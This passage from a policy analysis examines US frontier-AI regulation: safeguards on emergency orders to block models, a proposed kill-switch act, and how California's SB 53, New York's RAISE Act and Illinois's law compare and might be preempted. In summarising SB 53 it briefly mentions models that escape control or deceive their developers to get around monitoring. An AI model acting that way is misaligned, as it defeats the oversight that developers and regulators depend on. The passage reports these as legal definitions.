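Six days after the June letter, four House members from both parties, including Obernolte, sent Lutnick questions that could serve as an outline for a better law. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access.

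Rasser's proposal answers most of these. The government would carry the burden of proof. In an emergency, officials would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, such as Amazon's, against what they already knew about the model. They could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless they produced independently checked evidence and written reasons within 30 days. They could also take milder steps than a shutdown, such as requiring a patch for a narrow jailbreak.

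The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the House, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

| Safeguard | Likely effect in June 2026 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A high threshold for action | A minor jailbreak would not have been enough | FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act draft, for emergency orders |
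| An expiry date | None, if the limit was longer than 18 days | FRONTIER Act (45 or 90 days) |
| Independently checked evidence and written reasons | Anthropic would have known what to fix | Rasser's proposal; the FRONTIER Act requires at least a finding |
| A challenge in court | Useful only with a fast ruling | September Senate draft, which nobody introduced |
| Milder remedies | A patch instead of a shutdown | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act |
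| Secure funding for testers | A quicker check of Amazon's report | Obernolte's bill on CAISI |
| Fixed terms for the agency's leaders | More freedom to disagree with the White House | Rasser's proposal |

Had the FRONTIER Act applied in June, its threshold for an order would have mattered more than its time limit. The whole episode would have fitted within a single preliminary order. But to issue one, Lutnick would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult if weaker models sold to the public could do the same thing.

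It also matters who does the testing. Mills reported that the American AI Security Act would assign it to the NSA, but a civilian tester with no use for the models would have less of a stake in the results.

These limits would not help much if the law created a careful procedure for blocking models but still let officials use export controls for the same purpose, because that route is quicker and has no criteria. Congress would need to make the new procedure the only way to stop an American model's general release on safety grounds, while keeping export controls for cases such as the transfer of model weights to China.

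Strict safeguards also make the shortage of skilled testers more serious. If an order lapses after 30 days without proof, an agency with too few testers will lose cases it should have won, and it may also rush its work. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than others, though FDA staff disputed the data. If Congress wants short deadlines for officials, it will have to pay for enough testers to meet them.

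## Whether federal rules should replace state laws

Frontier developers' legal duties in the United States currently come from state laws. California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Congress therefore has to decide whether any federal bill would override these laws (preemption) or add to them.

A federal bill that adds a requirement can still reduce developers' duties overall if it replaces state laws. Suppose Congress required only that large developers publish a safety plan. If the federal law replaced the state laws, developers would have fewer duties than they have now, because they would no longer have to report incidents to California or prepare for Illinois's yearly audits. If it set a minimum and let states go further, their duties would stay about the same.

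This is why some opponents of regulation want a federal statute and some supporters of strict rules would prefer no statute to a weak one. Preemption matters less when the federal law is strong. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would burden developers more than anything a state now requires, whether or not state laws remained in force.

### What California and New York require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

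These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and every three months send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

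Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the law sets fines only for large developers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

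New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required yearly audits, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Hochul had made lawmakers agree to amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the audits and the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Much of the final text comes almost word for word from California's law.

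### How much the two laws conflict

The White House wants to avoid "50 discordant" state standards, according to the December 2025 order quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The table compares the California and New York laws to check whether they are discordant, using their texts and Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026).

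| Duty | California | New York | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ten topics, reviewed yearly | The same ten topics | Publish one document |
| Report on each new model | By the day of release | The same | Publish one report |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | Meet New York's deadline and file twice |
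| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months | The same | Send one summary to two agencies |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; large developers need an anonymous channel | Nothing specific to frontier AI | Follow California's rules |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | File and pay in New York |
| Top fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No action needed |

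A developer can comply with both laws by following the stricter rule in each row, and Cooley considers a single compliance programme feasible. The extra cost comes mostly from duplicate filing. If New York's separate paperwork took 200 hours a year at $395 an hour, it would cost $79,000, or less than 0.02 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

Gluck points out that neither law prescribes particular safety tests. This removes the most likely source of conflict, since two states could impose real costs by requiring different tests of the same model.

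In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that copies the same definitions but adds a yearly independent audit from January 2028. Law firms disagreed about what to call the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, called it an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, called it a "de facto national compliance standard". The second description fits better for now because one audit, though an added expense, could cover most of what all three states require.

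The laws could still diverge, because New York's financial regulator can add reporting requirements and California's technology department must recommend updates each year to the definitions in California's law.

The patchwork argument is stronger for AI laws outside frontier safety. HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework* repeats the administration's count of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. Most bills never pass, and many of these have nothing to do with frontier safety. But laws on chatbots and hiring often require changes to the product itself. New York requires companion chatbots to remind all users periodically that they aren't talking to a person, while California requires reminders every three hours for children. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, and Illinois has its own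 rules on AI in hiring. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide has to keep track of these rules without a compliance department, even though it has no frontier model.

Congress could therefore have a better reason to standardize hiring rules than to displace SB 53, for which the case is weak. Preempting "state AI laws" in general would mean using problems with the hiring rules to justify removing laws like SB 53.

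### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and an attempt later that year to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so his order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and called for a federal statute to preempt those laws. The statute was to spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump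 Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, but frontier safety was not among the listed exceptions.

The lawsuits have mostly been a threat so far. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But more than seven months after the order, the department had not challenged the California or New York frontier laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Wilson Sonsini thought the department might be more likely to challenge Illinois's audits.

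A challenge would be difficult. The government could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from elsewhere. A free speech argument might do better. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate posts, and a developer could similarly object to having to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

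In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to preempt state laws. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower version, a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. Roll Call reported that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The bar would also have covered a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data.

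The draft left courts to settle questions such as whether a duty to publish a safety report on the day of release regulates development or deployment. The draft would also have ended the authority of CAISI, the federal testing centre, after the same three years. Unless Congress acted, the states would have regained their power at the same time.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a different bargain, which would have overridden state laws but given the federal government the power to block unsafe models. The direction has changed since the election, and both Trahan's revision of 19 November and the December bills would let states keep stronger laws.

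### The argument for one national law

A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a different one for a single state, so the strictest large state can set the rule for everyone. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. Few developers would give up those states, so Illinois, with under 4 per cent of the population, can impose audits that will affect customers everywhere.

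Audits are a mild example of one state's rules affecting the whole country. If New York had kept its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its courts could have decided whether a model was available nationwide. The risk of one state deciding for the others is a better argument for preemption than duplicate paperwork, and it will become stronger if states move from requiring disclosure to requiring approval.

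Expertise is another argument for federal rules, because state agencies lack the classified knowledge that some tests for weapons risks require. Under the three state laws, reports go to California's emergency services office, New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency management agency. Each agency is another target for hackers and would have to protect sensitive details about how safeguards failed.

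Some companies that accept regulation want it to be national. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic supported SB 53 early on but said it would prefer a consistent federal approach.

### The argument for leaving states free

A single expert federal regulator would be a good reason to displace state law, but Congress has not created one. The 2025 moratorium would have left most of the field unregulated for a decade. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

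States can also enforce the law when federal officials are unwilling to act. In mid-November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether that is true. Preemption wouldn't necessarily stop such cases. The June draft would probably have allowed a suit under a general law against deceiving consumers but blocked one under SB 53.

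The history of data breach notification laws supports both sides. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their data was stolen. Every state had one by 2018, but Congress still hasn't passed a general version. Without the state laws, many victims would never have found out. But companies now have to follow fifty laws with different deadlines and definitions, and supporters of preemption fear the same will happen with AI. State laws on frontier AI have avoided this so far because New York and Illinois chose to copy California, but other states don't have to.

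### Possible compromises

A federal minimum is the simplest compromise, and the coalition of September 2026 asked the Senate for one. It would protect people in states that have no law and leave California free to go further. But it would do little to make the rules uniform, since states could still add tests, audits or bans.

A time-limited bar on state AI laws lets Congress try a national system without giving up state laws for good, but its length is hard to choose. At the doubling rate METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold during a three-year bar, and states would be unable to respond to models very different from the ones Congress had in mind. A one-year bar would be safer, but the SAFE AI Act's main duties would take 18 months to begin, so the bar could expire before there was a federal system to judge.

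Congress could instead displace a state duty only once a federal duty on the same matter is in force. A federal rule on reporting incidents would replace the state deadlines, while California's whistleblower protections would survive under a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which has no such protections. Lawyers would argue about what counts as the same matter, but this approach would remove much of the duplication without creating gaps. It also fits how the states treat their own cities. California's SB 53 stops local governments from writing rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, but the same law sets state rules on them.

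Some state laws already let developers satisfy a state reporting requirement by following a federal one. California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting rule for this purpose if it is at least substantially equivalent to their own, although New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its duties on risk assessment and audits, according to Wilson Sonsini. Congress could therefore spare developers much of the duplicate reporting by passing a strong enough reporting law, without preempting state laws.

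SB 53 lets California designate a federal "guidance document" as well as a federal law, and a developer that chooses to follow the guidance and then falls short violates state law. If NIST published guidance with a clear definition of an incident and a firm deadline, California could designate it and enforce it against any developer that chose to follow it, while Congress was still debating preemption.
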